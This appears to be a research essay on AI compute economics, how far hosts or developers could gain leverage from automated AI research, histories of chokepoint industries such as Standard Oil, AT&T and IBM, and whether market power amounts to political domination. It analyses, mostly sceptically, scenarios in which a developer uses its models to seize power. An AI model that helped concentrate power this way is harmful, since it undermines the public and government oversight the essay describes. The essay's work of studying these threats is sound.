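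The developer faces the same limit. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model can run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the developer can run only 1 percent as many. The first systems to match skilled professionals might cost more than the professionals do, which would delay the coup scenarios that rely on a huge AI workforce.

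Customers would also get unequal service. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everybody else, and said this was no longer true of AI. The insurer in Utrecht and a large bank could use the same model, but the bank could afford to run it for longer on each task.

More inference can partly make up for older weights. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these increase effective training compute roughly 13-fold a year. At that rate, the three- to tenfold gain in Ord's estimate is worth about five to eleven months of progress, while the best open-weight models trail the leader by about four to six months. A company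 with plenty of chips might therefore match the leader on some tasks with an open-weight model, though it could run only a tenth as many agents. This comparison is rough because the estimate of how much inference can substitute for training dates from 2023, and the amount varies by task.

Inference scaling makes compute more valuable, but it may reduce any single host's power, because agents can run in many smaller data centres while a large training run works best in one. Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective as a result. Rules that apply only above a training-compute threshold would also fail to cover some strong systems. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference.

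### Who has processors to spare?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It puts OpenAI's share at about 10 to 15 percent.

The OpenAI figure is based on the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity the company disclosed, enough for the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, but some were not yet installed. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11 percent of them. If it takes two, about 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14 percent. Epoch AI knows much less about Google and Meta, and calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

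Companies use the remaining processors to choose posts and advertisements for social networks, run open-weight models, and serve smaller developers and scientists. The owners could move some of these processors to frontier agents. Google is in the best position to do this because it has the processors and a leading model, and its AI lab probably uses slightly under half of its compute. Microsoft could do something similar with the OpenAI models it licenses. Amazon would need Anthropic's agreement to use Claude, or could settle for a weaker model.

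To redirect machines, Google would have to take them from cloud customers with contracts, and Meta from the recommendation systems that earn its money. But compute can change hands quickly. SpaceX transferred about 300,000 H100 equivalents by leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which had somewhat over a million at the end of 2025.

Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, using up to another 5 percent of the world's compute. OpenAI shares in the revenue from this but, as Epoch AI points out, has no operational control over the machines.

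The spare capacity may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Compute owners would then have much less capacity to redirect. The two developers would still be renting most of their machines, and could expand only as fast as chip makers and data-centre builders did.

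### When the extra computing goes into training

A developer can also use a lot of inference to produce better training material. Ord describes a loop in which a model solves problems slowly, using a lot of inference, and the developer then trains a new model to give the same answers quickly. The developer then repeats the process with the new model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched through possible moves, trained its network to predict what the search would choose, and used the improved network to search again. After 40 days of training it had an estimated rating of 5,185, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. The final network still scored 3,055 without any search. Someone who stole the weights but had hardly any compute could therefore have run a program that played like a professional, but would have needed more compute for search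 to reach the higher rating.

If the loop worked as well for language models, it would favour developers over hosts, because the developer would pay for the long computation once and every later copy would be cheap to run. Stolen or open weights would be worth more for the same reason. Outsiders might not notice the improvement until the developer released the result.

Ord doesn't know whether the method will work. A program can check who won a game of Go, but many questions have no such test, and the gains might soon level off. As of October 2025, he had not seen any laboratory use the method successfully for language models.

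### What would a hundred times more researchers achieve?

AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and experiments need compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two with a standard economic formula. If *L* is research labour, human or automated, *K* is the compute for experiments, and both have equal weight, research output is

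*R* = (½*L*ʳ + ½*K*ʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other in research. When σ is below 1, a shortage of either holds research back. When it is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully.

Let *L*, *K* and output all start at 1, and multiply labour by 100:

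- If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (½ × 1/100 + ½) = 1.98.
- If σ is 2, r is ½ and output is (½ × √100 + ½)² = 30.25.

With the lower elasticity, even unlimited labour could at most double output. The fivefold speed-up in the earlier example of a six-month lead would then be impossible without more compute. With the higher elasticity, about 12 times the labour would be enough, if progress speeds up in line with research output.

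The formula also shows what a host could do to a developer with automated researchers:

| Situation | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Then half the compute for experiments disappears | 1.00 | 28.66 |
| Half the labour disappears instead | 1.96 | 16.29 |

Automated researchers also run on compute, so a host can reduce a developer's research labour by disconnecting machines. Disconnecting half of everything would halve the output in both columns. A developer that replaces its staff with agents therefore gives its hosts leverage over work that people used to do without the hosts' machines.

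### The estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. The more the companies increased compute per employee in response, the easier it must be to substitute compute for employees.

The first estimate is 2.58, which would let automated researchers speed up progress a great deal. The second is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The second estimate is based on the assumption that researchers must test their ideas on models near the size of the leading ones, so each experiment takes more compute as models grow.

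Neither figure is reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts mix researchers with other staff. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. A wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time, which could have distorted both results, especially the second.

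Cunningham and colleagues avoid the formula and ask whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or compute. From past data, they estimate that 1 percent more research effort makes AI methods about 1 percent more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Progress keeps accelerating only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least another 1 percent, which works out to about 15 percent per full point.

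The recent figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and engineers at Anthropic have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be lower still, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising. They warn that if it crossed the threshold, small differences in skill between developers could become large differences in power.

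Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that an intelligence explosion requires fast enough growth in both the range of research tasks AI can do and the amount of research each unit of compute yields on the tasks it already does. He expresses each as a return that must exceed 1, and gets 3.45 for the first and only 1.07 for the second. Both exceeded 1 in 49 percent of his simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published estimates.

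The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. A developer whose agents can do most research tasks may still lack the processors to run enough of those agents, and would have to get more from someone else. Tadepalli also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could slow the developer further.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

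According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than humans.

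Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they had more compute than before.

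The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's public prices, and those in the top tenth by usage were each using more than $7,000. An outside laboratory that bought $7,000 a day for each of 1,000 researchers would pay $1.75 billion a year, assuming 250 working days.

OpenAI's figures also show how easily an owner or tenant can redirect compute. In August the company restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. The following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models in the research OpenAI analysed fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. The restriction therefore slowed the use of Astra far more than it slowed research as a whole.

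Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, and human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing code takes half of a project's time and review takes the other half, making the writing instant only doubles the project's speed. Anthropic has also listed 378 kinds of research task and rated how far AI has automated each. Tadepalli could not use the ratings because the company published only totals.

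The Decoder reports that Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000. A company that small would have far fewer employees who could object to an order or warn a regulator. It would also depend on the companies hosting its AI for almost all of its labor.

### What a copy of the weights is worth

| If this turns out to be true | Who gains most | Stolen or open weights |
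|---|---|---|
| Models need far more computing for each answer | Compute owners | Matter less for large jobs, more for a few hard tasks |
| Developers train the benefits of long computation into the weights | Developers | Matter more, because copies are cheap to run |
| Experiments limit AI research | Compute owners | Matter less, because extra agents add little |
| Agents can make up for scarce experiments | The developer with the best research agents | Matter more to anyone with many processors |

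In the third case, a rival that stole a leading research model would get less than twice its previous output, no matter how many agents it ran. The leader's past experimental results might be worth more to the rival than the weights, because it could use those results without repeating the experiments.

In the fourth case, the weights could be extremely valuable, but only to those with enough compute to run many agents. If the leader multiplied its research labour by 100 and a rival multiplied its own by only ten, the leader's output would rise 30-fold and the rival's about 4.3-fold. The rival would keep falling behind despite starting with the same model. A state or cloud company with millions of processors could run as many agents as the leader and keep up. An open release would give everybody the same agents, and the owners of the many processors now used to sort posts and advertisements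 could do the most with them.

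## Where did leverage settle in earlier layered industries?

It is too early to tell whether compute owners or developers will gain more from automated research. Similar contests in older layered industries are over or much further along. The histories of oil, railroads, telephones and computers show which layer's companies could make demands on the others, for how long, and why that ended.

### Standard Oil owned refineries rather than wells

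In 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil had 90 to 95 percent of American refining capacity, according to *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966). The industry's main product was kerosene for lamps. Standard Oil expanded from refining into the small pipelines that gather oil from wells, then into trunk pipelines to the East Coast, and much later into drilling and retail sales, according to *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly* (Priest, 2012).

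Standard Oil produced little crude itself, but the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911) that control of the refined product inevitably brought substantial power over the crude. This is because a well owner with only one large buyer has to take that buyer's price.

Refineries were fairly cheap to build, so something else must have kept Standard Oil's competitors out. Granitz and Klein's *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (1996) attributes Standard's power to its arrangement with the railroads. The railroads had agreed to divide the oil traffic and keep rates high, but each could gain by taking more than its share. Standard was large enough to police the agreement by moving its shipments from one line to another. In return, the railroads charged other refiners more and helped Standard buy them up. Whenever the railroads' agreement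 broke down, Standard's power over prices disappeared. A popular alternative explanation is that Standard sold below cost until its competitors failed, but the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* points out that this pays only if the company can raise prices afterwards without attracting new competitors.

Priest finds the existing explanations incomplete, so the question isn't settled. If Granitz and Klein are right, the leverage came from transport, even though a refiner collected much of the money.

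Standard's share of refining capacity fell to 82 percent in 1899, 70 percent in 1906 and 64 percent in 1911. It fell furthest behind in new regions and products. It bought only about a tenth of the oil from the Texas coast, where drillers made huge discoveries after 1900. Texas crude yielded little kerosene, and the state was prosecuting Standard's main marketing affiliate there. *The Petroleum Industry in Transition* (1980) argues that Texas antitrust law, largely by accident, hastened the growth of two new competitors, Gulf Oil and the Texas Company.

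Texas crude was suitable for fuel oil, and Standard Oil's share of the fuel oil market fell from about 85 percent in 1899 to 31 percent in the years before 1911. Standard still sold about three-quarters of the country's kerosene, but kerosene's share of the value of refined products fell from 86 percent in 1879 to 27 percent by 1914.

In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil and gave it at least six months to comply. Standard had to hand its shares in dozens of subsidiaries to its own stockholders, so the same people owned the pieces. ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911* concludes that the break-up did little for competition and made Rockefeller and his associates much richer. New oil fields had already weakened Standard more than the court did.

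### Producing states take over the wells

Three of Standard's descendants were among the "Seven Sisters", the companies that dominated international oil after 1945. In 1972 the seven produced three-fifths of the non-communist world's crude, according to MERIP's *OPEC's Decade* (1984). They also refined, shipped and sold it. *Public Interest, Private Profits* (Petrini, 2014) describes how Western governments left their dealings with producing countries largely to these companies. The arrangement was very profitable at first. In 1960 a barrel of Persian Gulf oil cost about 18 cents to produce and sold for $1.63.

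Iran tried to take control of its oil in 1951, but oil companies could get crude elsewhere, and a coup backed by the United States and Britain removed its government in 1953. By 1970 producing countries were in a stronger position. Libya's new military government demanded a higher "posted price", the reference price on which it taxed oil, and ordered production cuts when the companies refused.

The cuts hit Occidental Petroleum hardest, because this smaller American company had no other crude for its European refineries. Its chief executive asked Exxon, the largest of the seven, to sell him oil at cost. Exxon offered only the normal price, and Occidental gave in to Libya on 4 September. Exxon also had to accept new terms within weeks. The US State Department had discouraged the large companies from holding out, because it feared Libya would stop production and leave Europe short of oil.

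In January 1971, fifteen oil companies agreed to support each other in Libya. But the Gulf states refused to negotiate together with Libya, and the large companies, which got most of their oil from the Gulf, accepted separate talks. The companies offered to raise the posted price by 15 cents a barrel, while the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) had asked for 54. The agreement signed in Tehran gave Iran almost 49 cents on its light crude, so the companies gave up about 34 of the 39 cents in dispute. They could afford to because they passed the cost on to motorists and factories.

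According to EBSCO, further talks on oil prices collapsed on 12 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours. Days later the Gulf producers set the price themselves. Arab states also stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands, but the oil companies supplied both countries from elsewhere.

The seven companies owned 61 percent of the world's oil production in 1970 and 22 percent in 1981. But they kept much of the downstream business, and even in the early 1980s OPEC countries had less than 8 percent of the non-communist world's refining capacity. The five American companies among the seven earned $9.1 billion in 1982, up from $3.8 billion ten years earlier. The producing countries' leverage also depended on scarcity. In 1982, when demand was weak and the companies thought Nigerian oil too expensive, they bought most of what they needed from other countries.

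### Railroads favour their largest customers

Nineteenth-century farmers and refiners often had only one practical way to reach distant customers, the railroad. A railroad could put a shipper out of business by charging it more than its competitor.

Standard Oil received rebates on railroad rates from 1868. Crane's *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* explains that in some later years it also received drawbacks, which were payments from the railroad on oil that its competitors shipped. A railroad could defend a rebate on the ground that large, regular shipments cost less to carry, but a drawback is much harder to defend. In 1885 a railroad in Ohio charged Standard 10 cents a barrel and the independent oil man George Rice 35 cents, then paid Standard 25 of Rice's 35 cents, so the railroad kept 10 cents a barrel from each.

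Observatory's *The War on the Rebate*, a chapter from the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of Standard, also describes a refining firm that sued the Lake Shore railroad for discrimination and won. A new railroad had opened in the meantime, but the competition had not helped the firm. In PageTutor's copy of the chapter, the judge says Lake Shore gave the new railroad some of Standard's traffic on condition that it helped "keep the rates down for the Standard and up for everybody else".

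The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required reasonable, published rates, banned most discrimination between shippers and created a federal commission to enforce the rules. Court decisions soon weakened the commission. The Elkins Act of 1903 strengthened the penalties for rebates, and the U.S. Supreme Court later, in 1959, described both acts, as amended, as barring rebates "by any device whatsoever". In 1906 Congress let the commission set maximum rates. By then, almost twenty years after the first act, the railroads still owned the track but had lost much of their freedom to choose who used it and at what price.

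The state could act much faster in wartime. In December 1917, with freight trains stuck on the way to the eastern ports, President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads under a 1916 statute, the kind of authority that Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills. The government ran the railroads as one system, paid the owners rent based on their past earnings and returned them in March 1920. Trucks, cars and pipelines later gave many customers the alternative to rail that regulation had not provided.

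### AT&T refuses to connect its competitors

After Alexander Graham Bell's main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies began stringing wires. By 1907 they had about half of America's telephones. AT&T, which ran the Bell companies, controlled the best long-distance network and generally refused to connect competitors to it.

Suppose a town has 900 Bell customers and 100 customers of an independent company. If the two networks connect, everybody can call 999 people. If they don't, a Bell customer loses about 10 percent of those people, while an independent customer loses about 90 percent. A refusal to connect therefore harms the smaller network much more and gives new customers a good reason to join the larger one.

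In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, AT&T promised to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, though it did not have to connect its local exchange to a competitor's in the same town. It also agreed to stop buying competitors without approval and to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union. The government took over the telephone system in August 1918 but left AT&T's managers in place, and returned it a year later. In 1921 Congress made telephone mergers easier, and AT&T went on to serve most of the country.

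Microwave radio eventually made long-distance lines much cheaper to duplicate. MCI, a newcomer, built its own route between cities but needed AT&T's local wires to reach homes and offices. The main bottleneck had moved from the long-distance lines to the local ones. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local companies but kept the long-distance business, which soon faced strong competition. In 2005 one of the former local companies bought AT&T and took its name.

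Undersea telegraph cables gave Britain a different advantage. British firms owned most of the world's cables and the ships that repaired them. On 5 August 1914, hours after declaring war, Britain sent a ship to cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to send many messages by radio or over cables that other countries controlled, where British codebreakers could read them. In 1917 they deciphered a telegram sent over an American diplomatic line that passed through Britain. In it, Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. The telegram's publication helped bring the United States into the war. Cutting the cables had both restricted Germany's communications and helped Britain read them, the two advantages that Farrell and Newman describe. Long-distance radio weakened the cable monopoly in the 1920s.

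### IBM gives away the important parts

IBM dominated large computers but was late to small ones. To catch up quickly, it built its 1981 personal computer around a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, and let Microsoft sell the operating system to other manufacturers. The start-up Compaq announced a compatible machine the next year, after its engineers legally reproduced the one important piece of software IBM owned. In 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a new internal design, but most competitors and customers kept the old one.

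The programs customers cared about ran on any machine with Microsoft's operating system and a compatible processor, so a company could leave IBM without replacing its software, but leaving Microsoft was harder. Developers wrote programs for the system that most people used, which gave people another reason to keep using it.

The antitrust cases against IBM and Microsoft were badly timed. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in January 1982, five months after IBM's personal computer went on sale. It sued Microsoft in 1998 and proved that the company had illegally protected its monopoly, but an appeals court overturned the order to break the company up. Windows still runs on most desktop computers, but Microsoft lost influence because people began to do much of their computing on phones, where its operating system failed to attract enough apps.

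Apple and Google opened their mobile app stores in 2008. They approve apps and have charged commissions of up to 30 percent on many digital sales. Since 2024, EU law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones, but most people still use Apple's.

| Holder | Layer it controlled | What made it hard to bypass | Roughly how long | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Refining and pipelines | Favourable transport rates, then its own pipelines | 30 years | New fields and products, then a court |
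| Seven Sisters | Oil from well to pump | Alternative supplies, backing from Western governments | 25 to 30 years | Producing states |
| Railroads | Track | No cheap alternative route | Decades | Regulation, then trucks and pipelines |
| AT&T | Long-distance lines, later local wires | Customers' need to reach each other | About 90 years | Microwave radio and a break-up |
| Microsoft and Intel | Operating system and processor | Programs written for them | 25 years at full strength | Phones |
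| Apple and Google | Mobile app stores | Control of the phone's system | 18 years so far | Partly regulation |

### What does AI share with these industries?

According to a cloud company in the FTC's study, a few large customers get steep discounts on processors. These discounts are the closest parallel to the railroad rebate. A developer that gets chips later and at a higher price is in a position somewhat like Rice's. But there is no public evidence of a cartel among cloud companies, and the largest developers can divide their work among several of them.

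Programmers have written a great deal of code that depends on Nvidia's CUDA software, as they did with Windows. Models give owners such as OpenAI less protection, because an insurer that uses one can switch to another without asking its customers to switch too. A telephone customer who left AT&T might lose contact with most of the town, and people who leave WhatsApp face a similar problem.

Compute also loses its value faster than oil wells or railroad tracks. A nationalised oil well keeps its value for years, and the government can sell the oil to anyone. If a government seizes a data centre, newer chips soon outperform the machines inside, and it still needs foreign suppliers to replace them. Railroad tracks last for decades, whereas a compute provider has to buy new chips every few years to keep its advantage. This makes the provider's position easier to challenge, unless it is also the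 first to receive each new chip.

The largest difference from AI is that none of these industries sold a product that could plan, persuade or do research. Kerosene could not help Standard Oil find new oil fields, and AT&T's telephone network could not plan its lobbying. These companies got their way by withholding something or charging more for it, so we can learn about the power to stop from their histories, but very little about the power to direct. The histories are also a poor guide to the coup scenarios, in which a developer gains power by using its model rather than by refusing to sell it.

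AI that does research could also change how a lead ends. Standard declined because newcomers developed oil fields and products it had neglected, and IBM declined because it needed other companies' parts in a hurry. A developer with automated researchers might find the next product before its competitors, or design a part itself instead of buying it. But competitors could use the models it sells for the same purposes, for example to rewrite CUDA programs for other chips. To avoid helping them this way, the developer would have to keep its best research model to itself.

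The old chokepoints also weakened slowly. Standard Oil's share of refining capacity fell by a little under one percentage point a year between 1880 and 1911. Such a slow decline would offer little protection against a developer that needed only a few months, though no developer has yet held a lead like Standard's.

### Famous monopolies are a biased sample

Historians and courts pay more attention to industries in which somebody gained a great deal of power. Suppose 100 industries have several layers, ten of them develop a lasting chokepoint, and historians write mostly about those ten. Almost every book would describe a lasting chokepoint, even though the other 90 industries never had one. The four histories therefore can't establish how likely a lasting chokepoint is in AI.

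Concentration also brought little power in some less famous industries. Four companies controlled more than 75 percent of the world nickel market in the early 1980s, but MERIP reports that prices fell by more than half in the recession. Oil prices fell by only about 15 percent in the same period because the producing governments negotiated the cuts among themselves.

The choice of sources probably exaggerates the role of courts as well. A lawsuit leaves thousands of pages of evidence and a date on which the monopoly officially ended, whereas customers who gradually switch to another product leave much less evidence. A history of Standard Oil based only on the court record would date its decline to 1911, but by then competitors were supplying nearly 70 percent of the country's fuel oil.

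## Does market power in the stack amount to a capacity for political domination?

Standard Oil's market share gave it power over well owners and rival refiners, but none over the judges who broke it up. Warnings about AI companies often overlook this difference and conclude from a company's dominance of one layer of the stack that it could rule a country.

### What a monopolist would still need

Suppose one cloud company hosted every AI model that the Dutch use, so that the market's HHI was 10,000. The company tells parliament to pass a law in its favour by midnight or lose all AI services. Parliament might give in, because hospitals and banks would suffer along with the woman in Utrecht. But to rule the Netherlands, the company would also need:

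1. *Force, or a substitute for it.* Police officers can walk into a data centre and arrest the managers. The company would have to stop them.
2. *Control of officials.* Tax collectors, judges and generals would have to take its orders, or it would have to replace them.
3. *Obedience.* Banks, citizens and its own technicians would have to carry out instructions they believed to be illegal.
4. *Safety from the state's response.* The government could requisition the machines or call on its allies, and the company would have to hold out against both.

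If each of the four steps had a 30 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing them all would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. The 30 percent figure is invented, and it would be much too low for a company that already had an army, since soldiers make the later steps easier.

Companies have ruled countries before. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted Britain's East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by 1803 the company had nearly 200,000 soldiers. It lost its market power when Parliament ended its monopoly of British trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833, but its army and tax collectors kept it in power over much of India until the British state took over in 1858.

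### Money, influence and more money

The economist Luigi Zingales thinks economists have paid too little attention to the political power of companies. His *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) observes that some of the largest corporations of 2015 had more lawyers than the US Justice Department and enough money to capture a majority of elected representatives. By his account, they lacked only the power to wage war and the legal power to detain people, and some could arguably get governments to use those powers for them.

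He warns of a "Medici vicious circle", named after the bankers of Renaissance Florence, in which money buys political influence and the influence protects the money. Akimitsu, who draws on this work, infers that control of AI's inputs would tend to entrench itself. The Medici themselves were driven out of Florence, and became its hereditary dukes only after an emperor's army besieged the city and restored them in 1530.

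A circle of this kind can also run out of momentum. Suppose a company earns $100 million, spends 5 percent of its profit on politics, and gets back $8 in extra profit for every $1 it spends. The first $5 million brings in $40 million, 5 percent of that brings in another $16 million, and the total approaches

$100 million ÷ (1 − 0.05 × 8) = $167 million.

The company ends up two-thirds richer and then stops gaining. Its profit would grow without limit only if each dollar spent on politics kept returning at least $20, and returns would probably fall as the company ran out of favours to ask for. Zingales himself says the strength of the circle depends on conditions outside the market. Independent courts and limits on campaign money, for example, should weaken it.

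### Why officials defer without a bribe

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" in politics even when it spends nothing. Blokland explains the reasoning in *Politics is no Match for Business*. Voters punish governments for unemployment and stagnation, but companies decide where to invest and whom to hire. A government in a market economy can't order them to invest, so it has to offer inducements. An official who understands this will defer to business leaders without being "bribed, duped, or pressured".

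Blokland's example is the car factory that Tesla opened in the German state of Brandenburg in March 2022, with plans for 12,000 employees. Ministers met Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeatedly, and the authorities had to change zoning plans, provide roads and water, and move a railway station two kilometres. Musk complained about the number of rules, but Tesla still had to wait for environmental checks and objections from residents, so it could not start production in July 2021 as it had hoped.

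Lindblom mainly describes a power to obstruct. Companies can block a reform by warning that it will cost jobs, but they can't make a government do whatever they like. A cloud company planning a large data centre could block a reform in the same way. Lindblom also thought companies shaped what voters wanted, partly through advertising and the media, which would make their influence harder to notice. He considered this possibility important but thought it needed more research.

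David Vogel's *The Power of Business in America* (1983) challenges the idea that business always has the upper hand. Between 1965 and 1970 Congress passed as many consumer protection laws as in the previous 75 years, and business had initiated only a handful of them. Vogel thinks business influence probably reached its lowest point during the recession of 1974–75, when Lindblom's argument implies that governments should have been most anxious to please investors. Companies regained influence by organising. More than a hundred organisations, for example, worked together to defeat a bill that would have extended picketing rights on building sites. Business influence fell and recovered within a few years, although companies' role in the economy hardly changed.

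### Do technology companies rival states?

Ian Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, made the bolder claim in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021) that the largest technology companies increasingly behave as sovereigns because they own the digital space in which people live and governments work. His main example is the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol, when Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump and Amazon cut off Parler while public authorities were slow to act.

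The companies also outspend the government on AI research. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Paying for more of the technology doesn't mean the companies would win a confrontation with the federal government, which spends roughly $7 trillion a year in total.

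Stephen Walt of Harvard University replied to Bremmer that November. In extracts published in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he points out that states control the legitimate use of force and write the laws that give companies limited liability and other privileges. Huawei lost access to the chips it needed because a government blocked the sales. Drezner's *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing* makes a similar argument about Musk, who needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and then had to accept the European Union's rules for it.

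Bremmer had already conceded part of this by acknowledging that servers, money and staff are all in some state's territory. Later events also weakened his example of Facebook suspending Trump. Trump won the presidency again in 2024, and in January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension.

By then the more worrying possibility was that technology companies and the state would combine their power, as Bremmer warns in *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025). In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he cites Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. Walt's reply doesn't cover this case, because a company owner who works through the state can use its officials and laws.

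But Musk had this authority only as long as the president wanted him to. He left the government at the end of May 2025, and within a week Trump threatened to cancel his companies' federal contracts.

### Western Union and the election of 1876

Western Union carried most American telegrams in 1876, when the presidential election ended in dispute. The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, had 184 electoral votes, one short of a majority. Both parties claimed another 20, and the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, needed all of them to win.

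Western Union's president was a Republican. The company also worked closely with the Associated Press, whose agent in the Midwest, William Henry Smith, was a friend of Hayes and had helped him win the nomination. Tim Wu writes in *The Master Switch* (2010) that Western Union gave Hayes's side access to the Democrats' telegrams.

There is better public evidence for a different leak. Congressional committees demanded the parties' telegrams, and the company at first resisted but handed over about 30,000 in early 1877. Republicans kept some of them. In October 1878 the New York Tribune published coded messages in which Democrats had discussed buying electoral votes, but by then Hayes had been president for a year and a half.

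If Wu is right, a private network gave one party valuable information at a critical moment. That was a serious abuse, but it fell well short of choosing the president. State election boards certified the disputed votes, and a commission of senators, representatives and Supreme Court justices awarded them all to Hayes by eight votes to seven. Western Union could not make any of them obey. Hayes was also the one with jobs to hand out, and he later appointed Smith to a customs post in Chicago.

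### Starlink in Ukraine

Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX. Terminals arrived within days. Governments soon paid for part of the service, though Bremmer describes it as free. The US aid agency bought 1,333 of the first 5,000 terminals it delivered.

Bremmer also says Musk later refused to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for a drone attack on Russia's fleet, even though the Pentagon asked him to. Musk confirms he refused. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said he had switched the coverage off, but Isaacson corrected this after Musk said it had never been on. Musk has also said that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from activating it without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. No public record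 shows that President Biden gave one.

A Reuters investigation in 2025 reported that Musk had ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, and that Ukrainian troops lost their connections during an advance. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Either decision would mean that a company owner had affected a military operation without answering to voters. There is much less evidence for Bremmer's stronger claim that Musk "single-handedly altered the trajectory of a war". Ukrainian drones still attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol that October. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which gave a government a contract to enforce. SpaceX could influence what Ukraine's soldiers could do, but the soldiers still took their orders from Kyiv.

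### Beijing stops a share sale

Alibaba ran China's largest online marketplace, and its affiliate Ant Group ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Ant was about to raise at least $34 billion by selling shares. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

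In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for making merchants sell only on its platform. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. Bremmer's original essay, which Drezner quotes, appeared months after the fine but still listed Alibaba among the companies that had taken over functions of the state. In his 2025 revision Bremmer describes Chinese technology companies as serving the Communist Party's goals.

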